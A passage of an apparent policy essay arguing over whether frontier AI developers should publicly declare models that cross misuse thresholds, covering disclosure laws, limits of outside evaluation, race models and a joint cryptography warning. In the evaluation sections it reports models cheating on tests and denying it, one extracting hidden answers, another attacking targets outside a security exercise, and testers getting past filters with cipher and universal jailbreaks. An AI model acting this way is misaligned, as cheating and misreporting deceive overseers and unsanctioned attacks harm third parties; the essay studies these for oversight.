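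This would close the gap that SB 53 leaves for unreleased models, but it would still depend on the company's own definitions. "First observes" is also hard to apply. A model may pass one test for a dangerous capability in March, fail a better one in April and do well in a trial with real people in June. Requiring the company to announce the March result would cause some false alarms, but letting it wait for the June result might lead it to put off the trial.

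Ball later turned part of the idea into a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which would cover developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. Like the state laws, it would make them publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But it would count the first time a model reached one of those thresholds as a critical safety incident, in the same category as a theft of unreleased weights.

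This resembles a duty to declare, but the draft does not require developers to tell the public about each incident. A developer's framework would have to state whom the developer will notify outside the company and by when, and the draft leaves most of those choices to the developer. A framework that promised a confidential notice to a federal agency within 30 days might well satisfy the draft. The draft also doesn't specify whether a model has "attained" a threshold when the developer merely can't rule out that it has. If such a model doesn't count, a company in Anthropic's position with Claude Opus 4 would have had no incident to report.

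The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the draft, treating violations as unfair or deceptive business practices. Ball also included a three-year ban on new state rules requiring developers to disclose their models' capabilities or safety assessments. The ban would probably block much of what California and New York now require. The bill would therefore require more than the states do on threshold crossings, but it would also prevent them from strengthening their own disclosure rules.

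In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) focus on models that a company's own staff use for important work, such as AI research or generating training data. They note that SB 53 and the EU code both address internal use but don't specify what a company should disclose about it. They offer 15 example disclosures, covering what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it applies and who is in charge.

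The item most relevant to misuse is how far a developer's internal models are ahead of its public ones in areas such as cyberattack. The developer would also report scores on a few standard tests of programming and AI research after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. This reporting could reveal a sudden jump in ability before any customer had access to the model. It would not necessarily reveal that a model had crossed a biological weapons threshold, because the list is mainly about AI systems that do AI research and no item covers that finding directly.

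Charnock and colleagues take the risks of disclosure seriously. Competitors could learn about a new model from details of computing use long before its release, and news of a company shifting resources toward internal research might push others to speed up. But they think companies could avoid most of the harm by publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. They point out that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it. At least one company has therefore found early disclosure tolerable, though it chose what to disclose and when.

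### Private, delayed and unnamed declarations

A developer could also declare a dangerous model only to a regulator. The EU's two-week notice and the quarterly state summaries already work this way, much as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1991 to exchange some missile figures in confidence. A regulator can read test results that would be risky to publish, such as which steps in making a pathogen the model helped with most. It can also compare different companies' claims. But customers and voters learn nothing unless the regulator acts, and they cannot judge whether it should have acted.

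Charnock and colleagues suggest delayed publication for facts such as how an internal model is related to the company's public ones. A regulator could receive these facts at once and the public a little later. The delay would protect a company's lead over its competitors and give it time to fix its safeguards. But it would have to be short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, so with a 90-day delay the public would have learned about the first model only after the second was released.

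Someone could also announce that a model had crossed a threshold without naming the model. New York's office could do something like this from 2028, when it must start producing a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about safety incidents and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Withholding the model's name would allow hospitals, DNA suppliers and network operators to be warned of a new danger without pointing attackers to a particular product.

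Anonymity would be hard to preserve because so few companies build frontier models. If five companies are equally likely to have the unnamed dangerous model and three truthfully deny having it, the probability for each of the other two rises from 20 to 50 percent. Denials by unarmed ships would expose the armed ones in the same way. An AI company can't order its competitors to stay silent the way the Navy orders its ships to, and a competitor with a safer model would have a good commercial reason to deny having the dangerous one.

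## What an outsider can check about an AI model

A developer that publishes test results asks outsiders to trust that it ran the tests well and reported them fairly. How much outsiders can check depends on their access. A customer can only use the finished product, while an auditor inside the company may be able to read the original results and question the people who ran the tests.

### The public and the paying researcher

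A member of the public can show that a product gave a certain answer on a certain day. If the answer gave detailed help with something dangerous, the user has found a hole in the safeguards. But most users can't tell whether the help would work, because a wrong laboratory protocol looks much like a right one to someone who has never grown a virus. A refusal is even less informative, since it looks the same whether or not the model could have helped.

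Users can't even be sure which model replied, and they can't reliably tell from the quality of the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a service passing requests between users and models could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the reply on its way to the user.

A researcher can pay for access to a model's API (application programming interface), which lets a program send the model requests automatically. They can then try a forbidden request in a thousand different wordings and count how many get through. The count is a good measure of what an attacker can get from the product, but a poor one of what the model could do without its safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that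 usage limits can leave researchers with too few results for reliable statistics. Researchers also can't begin this testing until the product is released, when attackers can use it too.

Outsiders can still study released models carefully, as METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, regularly does. In November its staff reported that public models were quickly getting better at AI research and that their abilities in it were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

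Customers and paying researchers can't test a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Charnock and colleagues mention in their paper on internal deployments that Anthropic's employees were widely using the company's Mythos model late in its development. A rival navy can at least follow a ship it can't board, but outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists.

Models with published weights are much easier to examine. Anyone with enough computing power can remove the model's refusals and run whatever tests they like. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Independent researchers can therefore test open models to get a rough idea, months late, of what closed models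 could do. They can't use an open model to check a claim about a particular closed one, because two models with similar average scores may be good at different things.

### Why failed tests prove less than successful ones

A test can show that a model is able to break into a realistic practice network without help, but a model that fails the test a hundred times may still be able to do it.

Suppose that the model has the same chance $p$ of success on every try, and that the tries are independent. The chance that $n$ tries all fail is $(1-p)^n$. After 100 failures, the highest success rate that an evaluator can't exclude at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce such a run of failures 5 percent of the time:

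$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%$$

The table gives the chance that a 100-run test would miss abilities of different strengths, and the chance that an attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed at least once.

| True success rate per try | Chance that 100 test runs all fail | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 63% |
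| 0.5% | 61% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 5% | Over 99.9% |

If a model succeeds at a task in only 1 percent of runs, an evaluator would need 299 runs to cut the chance of never seeing it succeed from 37 percent to 5 percent. Running that many is easy with exam questions but expensive if each run is a day-long attack on a simulated company.

A 1 percent success rate matters more when failed attempts are easy to repeat. A hacker may be able to set an AI agent on the same target repeatedly and needs only one success. Someone trying to grow a pathogen can't make 1,000 attempts if each one takes weeks in a laboratory. A model's failure in 100 tests is therefore more reassuring about biological weapons than about cyberattacks, if the tests are equally realistic.

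The calculation covers only bad luck, not weak elicitation. A hundred runs with a poor prompt mostly measure what the model does with that prompt. More runs won't fix this, just as a longer count couldn't fix the uneven background radiation on the *Slava*. The evaluator has to try better prompts, better software and more computing time. *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a flyingpenguin blog post critical of METR, cites a June 2026 study in which the AI Security Institute found that models' scores changed with the number of tokens and attempts they were given.

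Better tools can also make a correct result out of date. Say a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It will complete $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6 percent, of its attempts, and a 100-run test will more likely than not record no successes. A year later someone connects the unchanged model to software that catches most of its mistakes, raising its success rate on each step to 90 percent. It now completes $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, of its attempts.

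A model may also perform worse in a test than it would in real use.

A model's successes need checking too, because it can cheat. When the AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

In June, METR (2026) found that the result of a model evaluation depended heavily on how it counted cheating. It was estimating the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model had exploited bugs in the tests and broken their rules. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them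 as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense in a programming test. But in a misuse test it could understate how dangerous the model is, since extracting hidden files is some evidence that the model can hack.

### Evaluators who get past the safeguards

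Developers sometimes give selected evaluators a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no training to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters around it. If this version can't do a task, the safeguards aren't the reason. Evaluators may also get to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can help them tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

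Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, because the evaluators see only the text going in and coming out. With gray-box access, they can also train the model further on their own data, or see the probability it gives each possible next word. Further training can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. The probabilities let an evaluator estimate the chance of a rare success without waiting for one to occur. White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change the model's internal calculations. Developers worry that deeper access could let somebody work out the model's design or steal its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes gray- and white-box access as "currently highly limited", and notes that even black-box access is up to the developer.

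Outside evaluators also have little time. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though the EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with less than three weeks usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong.

Anthropic gave METR ten business days for its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It said it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's summary appears in the model's system card, where a hurried reader could easily mistake it for an endorsement of the biology findings, which METR had not examined. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

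OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of them "railfree", and access to the raw chain of thought. METR agreed with OpenAI that the model fell short of the company's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. But the cheating had spoiled METR's own measurement, so it relied on the general trend in AI and on other test scores from OpenAI. This made its judgement less independent than it looked. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

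The AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the cyber filters off. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, when told only to complete a security exercise, attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. The result is good evidence of what GPT-6 Astra will attempt. It is weak evidence of whether the attacks would have worked, because another language model simulated the whole scenario and no real computer's defences were tested.

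The institute had good reason to use a simulation. During one of its own tests, which it disclosed in August, AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 1 it could resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had originally allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. The new controls make the tests safer but may also make it easier to miss an ability that depends on the internet.

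Anthropic and OpenAI let the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attack non-public versions of their filters. According to Charnock and colleagues, the government testers found several ways through, including requests disguised in cipher and "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safeguards on many kinds of request. The companies then used these findings to strengthen the filters. Outside testing is most useful when it finds a jailbreak that works, because a single one proves that there is a hole, and the companies would have learned much less if the testers had found none.

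Politics can also cut off access, so even a government evaluator can't count on seeing a foreign company's model before the public does. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, with the British institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House had dropped the request by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

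### Auditors inside the company

An auditor with access to records and staff can ask which unreleased models exist, which tests the company ran on them, and whether it left any bad results out of its public report. Such access is new. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

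Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation, between August 12 and October 29, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. The investigation wasn't about misuse, but an auditor of biology tests would need much the same access.

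METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

The inside access also revealed a disagreement that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was more hesitant, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement therefore matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. In its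 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In its May 2026 review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject, partly because it relied on a staff survey that included too few people and asked questions that were too coarse.

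A company that gives an auditor this much access can still decide how much of the evidence the public sees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence.

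METR is more credible than Anthropic on this question because it isn't selling the model. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free tokens. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose future access if it criticized a company's redactions, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism.

An auditor with complete access still could not settle every dispute about a misuse threshold. If the policy defines the threshold as whether a model can "significantly help" a novice, two auditors could disagree after reading the same files.

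### Proving which model ran

Even a careful evaluator can test a different model from the one that customers get. METR's summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation (2026) consists of observations from September 23 about an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model on November 9. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, describes a substantial gap in ability between the early version of Mythos Preview that the AI Security Institute first tested and the final version.

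In November 2026 Anthropic and several academic partners published FlashProve, a working prototype for proving which model produced a reply. The provider first computes a "commitment", a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. With each reply, it produces a mathematical proof that those weights generated that reply. The user's own computer checks the proof against the commitment. If an evaluator published the commitment with the test results, customers could check that they were getting the model the evaluator had tested.

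The difficulty is the amount of computing these proofs require. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that producing the proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, took roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was nearly 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check.

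No company will use that much computing power to prove every customer's conversation, but it might for a safety test. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single high-end chip. If long runs take no more time per token than short ones, it could prove a hundred test runs of 10,000 tokens each in about two and a half hours.

Anthropic doesn't promise that the prototype's published design, formally verified version and running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. A proof about the weights also doesn't show that the provider has kept the same filters around the model, and those filters matter a great deal for preventing misuse.

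Secured hardware could do a similar job. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that even its owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and it can sign a statement of what it has run. The developer would load the encrypted weights, and the evaluator would load a set of secret questions. The enclave would run the test and sign the score together with fingerprints of the model and the questions. The evaluator would never see the weights, and the developer could not train its model on the questions. Both would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

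Charnock and colleagues think that such tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for instance, still require everyone involved to be online at once. Signed results from dangerous-capability tests of frontier models have been proposed but are not yet routinely available.

Either method could prove that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the evaluator had used good prompts or that the developer had no stronger model elsewhere. Similarly, the tags proposed for Tomahawk canisters would have identified approved missiles but would not have revealed a stockpile hidden on land. To look for undeclared models, an auditor would have to account for the company's computing, because training a frontier model takes too much of it to hide easily from someone with the full records. METR had planned a narrower check of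 how Anthropic divided its computing between improving its models' abilities and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

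## Should developers have to declare publicly?

Imagine a law that made every developer of frontier models announce, by name, each model that it believes to be over a threshold for catastrophic misuse or can't rule out. The case for such a law has three premises:

1. The public bears most of the risk from a dangerous model.
2. Developers gain by understating that risk.
3. Naming the model lets other people prepare defenses and hold the developer to the safeguards it promised.

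Even if all three are true, the law would be a bad idea if the announcements did more harm than good. The Navy's reasons for silence are claims that announcements cause harm, so we need to check whether each one also applies to AI models.

### Who bears the risk and who gains from silence

The first premise is true. If someone started an epidemic with a model's help, most of the people who died would not be the developer's customers. The developer would suffer too, but a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, even if the epidemic costs everyone else ten times as much. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a mathematical study of competing AI firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that each firm cares about a disaster only because it would end the firm's profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

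People who bear a risk aren't entitled to every fact about it, though. Under NCND, the Navy doesn't tell a base's neighbors whether nuclear weapons are there unless there is an accident. The Navy can argue that the weapons also protect the neighbors, and that they can vote out the government that keeps the secret. An AI company has a weaker case for secrecy because the public can't vote out its managers.

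The second premise is only partly right. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies on what they publish, found that they disclose less about risks than about capabilities. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) explains that a company might withhold worrying results even from a government because it fears leaks, lost trade secrets and damage to its reputation.

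But developers can also make money from dangerous abilities, since a bank will pay for a model that finds security flaws. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. A company in that position may want to exaggerate its models' dangers at some times and play them down at others. That still supports a duty to declare on fixed terms, but the law would have to guard against exaggeration as well as concealment.

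### What naming a model adds

Many defenders need to be warned of a threat more than they need to know which model poses it. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital can respond by patching its computers, and it would patch the same ones even if it knew which model to worry about.

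A model's name is more useful to those deciding about a particular product, such as a university about to give every student an account or a website that hosts downloadable models. They also need to know what kind of harm the model could help with and whether safeguards block it.

Too much detail could help attackers as much as defenders. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues illustrate this in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) with a treasure hidden in one of two places. A defender and an attacker each search one place. If only one of them picks correctly, that one takes the full value, and otherwise they split it. With no information, each expects half. If only the defender learns the location, the defender expects three-quarters. If both learn it, each again expects half, so publishing the location leaves the defender no better off than if neither knew it.

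Many warnings help defenders more than attackers. A warning to replace a certain kind of lock, for example, helps the lock's owner more than a burglar who can already open it. A sensible duty to declare would therefore cover the existence and type of the danger, but not technical details that would mainly help an attacker.

The name matters most for holding a developer to its promises, as the Midas Project tried to do with GPT-5.3-Codex. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that if nobody publishes anything about an outside review, the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems the reviewers found.

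However, a company can change its promises. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, mentions that the Midas Project also logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. A declaration should therefore identify the version of the framework that applied to the model. It should also include evidence that the safeguards work. The Transparency Index found only three companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) that published tests of how well their safeguards worked.

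### Thieves, misusers and deterrence

The Navy argues that silence about which ships carry nuclear weapons protects the warheads from thieves and saboteurs. That makes sense when 100 ships look alike and 20 carry them. But a thief who wants a dangerous AI model can start with each leading company's newest and most expensive one, even without a declaration. A declaration would reveal more about a little-known specialized biology model or an unreleased model.

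Stealing a model is also harder to undo than stealing a warhead. The thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so the company may not notice, and nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. That is a good reason to let a developer take the days or weeks it might need to tighten its security before it announces anything, but it doesn't justify silence for as long as the model exists.

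The Navy's argument about denying useful information to an enemy has a closer parallel in AI. A declaration could tell a would-be misuser which of several chatbots to try. But anyone with a credit card can try a released model, whereas nobody outside the Navy can look into a ship's missile tube. A hacker can quickly find out which model writes working code, but a novice trying to grow a virus can't judge the answers as easily, so an official statement that one model gives good advice would help the novice more.

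In an invented example, ten would-be attackers each choose one of five chatbots at random, and only one of the five could help them. On average two attackers choose that chatbot, and if its safeguards stop 90 percent of attackers, an average of 0.2 get help. If a declaration sends all ten attackers to that chatbot, the average rises to 1. To bring it back down to 0.2, the developer would have to improve the safeguards to stop 98 percent of attackers. If the attackers would have tried all five chatbots anyway, the declaration makes no difference.

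A declaration would do more harm if anyone could download the model's weights, because attackers could remove the safeguards. It would then increase the number of attackers who get help from two to ten. Declaring would be much more useful before the developer published the weights, when outsiders could still object and the developer could change its mind.

Deterrence is the weakest of the Navy's arguments for secrecy when applied to an AI company. The possibility that a commercial chatbot could explain how to grow a virus doesn't deter anyone from attacking the United States. Armed ships are harder to destroy when an enemy can't tell which ones they are, but secrecy about dangerous chatbots offers nobody similar protection. Uncertainty about which requests the company monitors, or when it calls the police, might deter people from misusing a model, but the company can keep those details secret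 and still declare the model.

The Navy's unofficial reason for silence applies almost exactly to AI developers. Silence kept the Navy's ships welcome in ports where voters might have turned them away, and it could keep a developer's customers from leaving. A company would want silence for this reason, but it is a poor reason for the public to allow it, because the benefit depends on people not learning something they would act on.

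The Navy also doesn't let unarmed ships say they are unarmed, because their denials would expose the armed ones. If denials by developers of safe models exposed the dangerous models, the public would learn what a duty to declare is meant to reveal. So none of the Navy's reasons seems strong enough to justify hiding that a released model with safeguards is over a threshold. Those reasons are stronger for unreleased models, at least until the developer has secured them.

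### Would declarations make developers race?

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommended reporting when a model passes a dangerous threshold, but warned that competitors might learn from such results that they were behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. None of the Navy's official reasons for secrecy covers this risk.

The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

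A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is high, skill tends to matter more than corner-cutting.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, $\Delta$. To overtake, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level just below $s - \Delta$. This is worthwhile if $s - \Delta$ is greater than $(1-e)s$, the payoff it expects from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only

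$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or 1, if that is lower. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these overall chances of disaster:

| Enmity ($e$) | Importance of skill ($\mu$) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
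| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is lowest when no company knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, but a company usually has some idea of its own abilities, so it is more realistic to compare the last two columns. Sharing that knowledge doubles the risk in the third row and reduces it in the fourth and fifth. Only weak teams take big risks when capabilities are private, and they seldom win if skill matters a lot. If capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes big risks when a rival is close behind.

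In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, which has two states as the competitors, state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[-m(k_i-k_j)]}$$

where $k$ is capability minus safety and $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race. At $m = 0$ the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 77 percent of the time at $m = 6$ and 98 percent at $m = 20$.

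Public knowledge was safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. With enmity at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, private knowledge became safer at about $m = 6$. When luck matters, a state gains less by cutting corners, and a state that sees it is far behind has little reason to try. But public knowledge can also make a state speed up when it sees that a close rival is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States had not been hurrying its own satellite program, but it sped up after Sputnik and launched a satellite about four months later.

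There is also some experimental evidence that competitors behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a game that could end at any time after the first five rounds. According to the paper, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. Company boards may not behave like players in a game, but they might well feel the same pressure if a rival pulled ahead.

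Both racing models are about accidents in building a technology, not misuse of a finished product. The competitors also choose their safety level only once. In practice AI companies keep releasing models and can respond to what their rivals do, which may make openness more attractive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. If a firm can hide its progress for a period $L$, and safety advances at a fraction $g$ of the firm's top speed, the firm can secretly build a lead of

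$$L(1-g)$$

With a six-month delay and $g = 0.5$, the lead is worth three months of development at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a long delay makes cheating too tempting. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, perhaps by having an outside evaluator work inside the company.

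Greater openness doesn't always help, even in models like this. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can't restart development after stopping and aren't sure their rival is rational. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop. If detection becomes faster still, firms regain the incentive to stop early.

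These results don't make a strong case against declaring released models. Rivals can test a released model themselves, so they are unlikely to need a declaration to learn that they are behind. Declaring an unreleased model might tell them this, but the developer could instead inform the government of the danger without revealing the model's design, computing power or training data, which *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) calls "differential disclosure". However, rivals who can't see one another's progress may find it harder to trust an agreement to slow down, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

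### Why market pressure is not enough

The unraveling argument against a law requiring public declarations works badly for AI. The argument is that if developers could rule out that their models had reached a misuse threshold, they would say so, and customers would assume the worst about everyone else. Silence would then give dangerous models away, so a law might seem unnecessary.

One problem is that it's hard to prove a model safe. One company might announce after a careful trial that its model hasn't reached a threshold, and another might say the same after a day of testing with poor prompts. Most customers couldn't tell the difference.

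A developer may also be silent because it doesn't know whether its model is over the threshold. Suppose there are ten developers with one model each. Three know that their model is over, three know that theirs isn't, and four haven't tested properly, though two of those four models are over. If the three that can rule it out say so, seven developers remain silent. Five of the seven have a model over the threshold, but only three are hiding a known result. Customers would therefore have good reason to be wary of a silent developer, though they would often be wrong to accuse it of a cover-up.

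Unraveling also requires customers to treat danger as bad news, and a customer who wants the best available model for hacking or virology may not. In the food market, unraveling is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites research on nutrition labels showing that sellers of healthier food tend to label it voluntarily, while sellers of less healthy food often don't. Compulsory labels, by contrast, change what people buy.

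An AI law could borrow from this by requiring every developer to give one of four answers for each misuse threshold: crossed, not ruled out, ruled out, or not adequately tested. The four developers who hadn't tested would have to admit it, and customers would no longer have to guess what their silence meant. But "ruled out" would be no easier to verify, because measuring how much a chatbot would help a terrorist is much less reliable than measuring the sugar in a breakfast cereal.

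### Testing less, boasting and warning too often

A badly designed duty to declare would reward developers for not testing. If a company thinks a trial has a 30 percent chance of forcing a declaration that would lose it $100 million in sales, the trial has an expected cost of $30 million on top of the cost of running it. The company could also choose an easy test. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies may prefer evaluations that aren't rigorous enough, and that outside evaluators may provide them if companies prefer to work with lenient evaluators.

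Developers should be no better off for skipping tests than for finding out that a model is dangerous. A law could require specified tests and treat an untested model as over the threshold until its developer showed otherwise. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small to deter a company that could save $30 million by breaking the law. Some tests also need legal protection. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that someone who got a model to reveal nuclear secrets might commit a crime by handling the answer, even if they were testing whether the model was dangerous.

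A duty to declare could also give developers an official excuse to boast. During the missile race of the 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped to discourage the Americans, but they built missiles faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An AI company that exaggerated its model's abilities could likewise impress investors and frighten competitors.

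Developers are less tempted to use a declaration to boast if it brings burdens such as stricter filters, outside testing or fewer customers. OpenAI's announcement about Astra was more believable because the company also limited who could use the model's strongest hacking abilities. Even that limit isn't conclusive evidence, since exclusivity can be good marketing.

Cautious over-declaration may be harder to prevent. If the law punishes developers only for failing to declare a dangerous model, a sensible lawyer will advise them to declare everything. Suppose 10 of 40 models are over a threshold, and developers declare 30 to be safe, including those 10. Only one warning in three is then right, and hospitals and customers may start ignoring them. It would help to use separate labels for "crossed" and "not ruled out", require developers to publish the main reason for each label, and penalize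 exaggeration as well as concealment. Developers would still need protection for honest mistakes.

These objections are good reasons to design the duty carefully, but weaker reasons to have no duty, because companies can avoid tests, boast or issue vague warnings even without a law.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

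They did not name the affected algorithms or models, and they withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. But they gave defenders a clear instruction to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind intended to resist quantum computers. The US standards for it rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

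This is good evidence that a public warning can be useful without the technical details. A bank can start replacing its encryption without knowing how the attack works. It doesn't need the model's name either, which counts against the claim that defenders need it. Naming an unreleased model might mainly have helped people who wanted to steal it.

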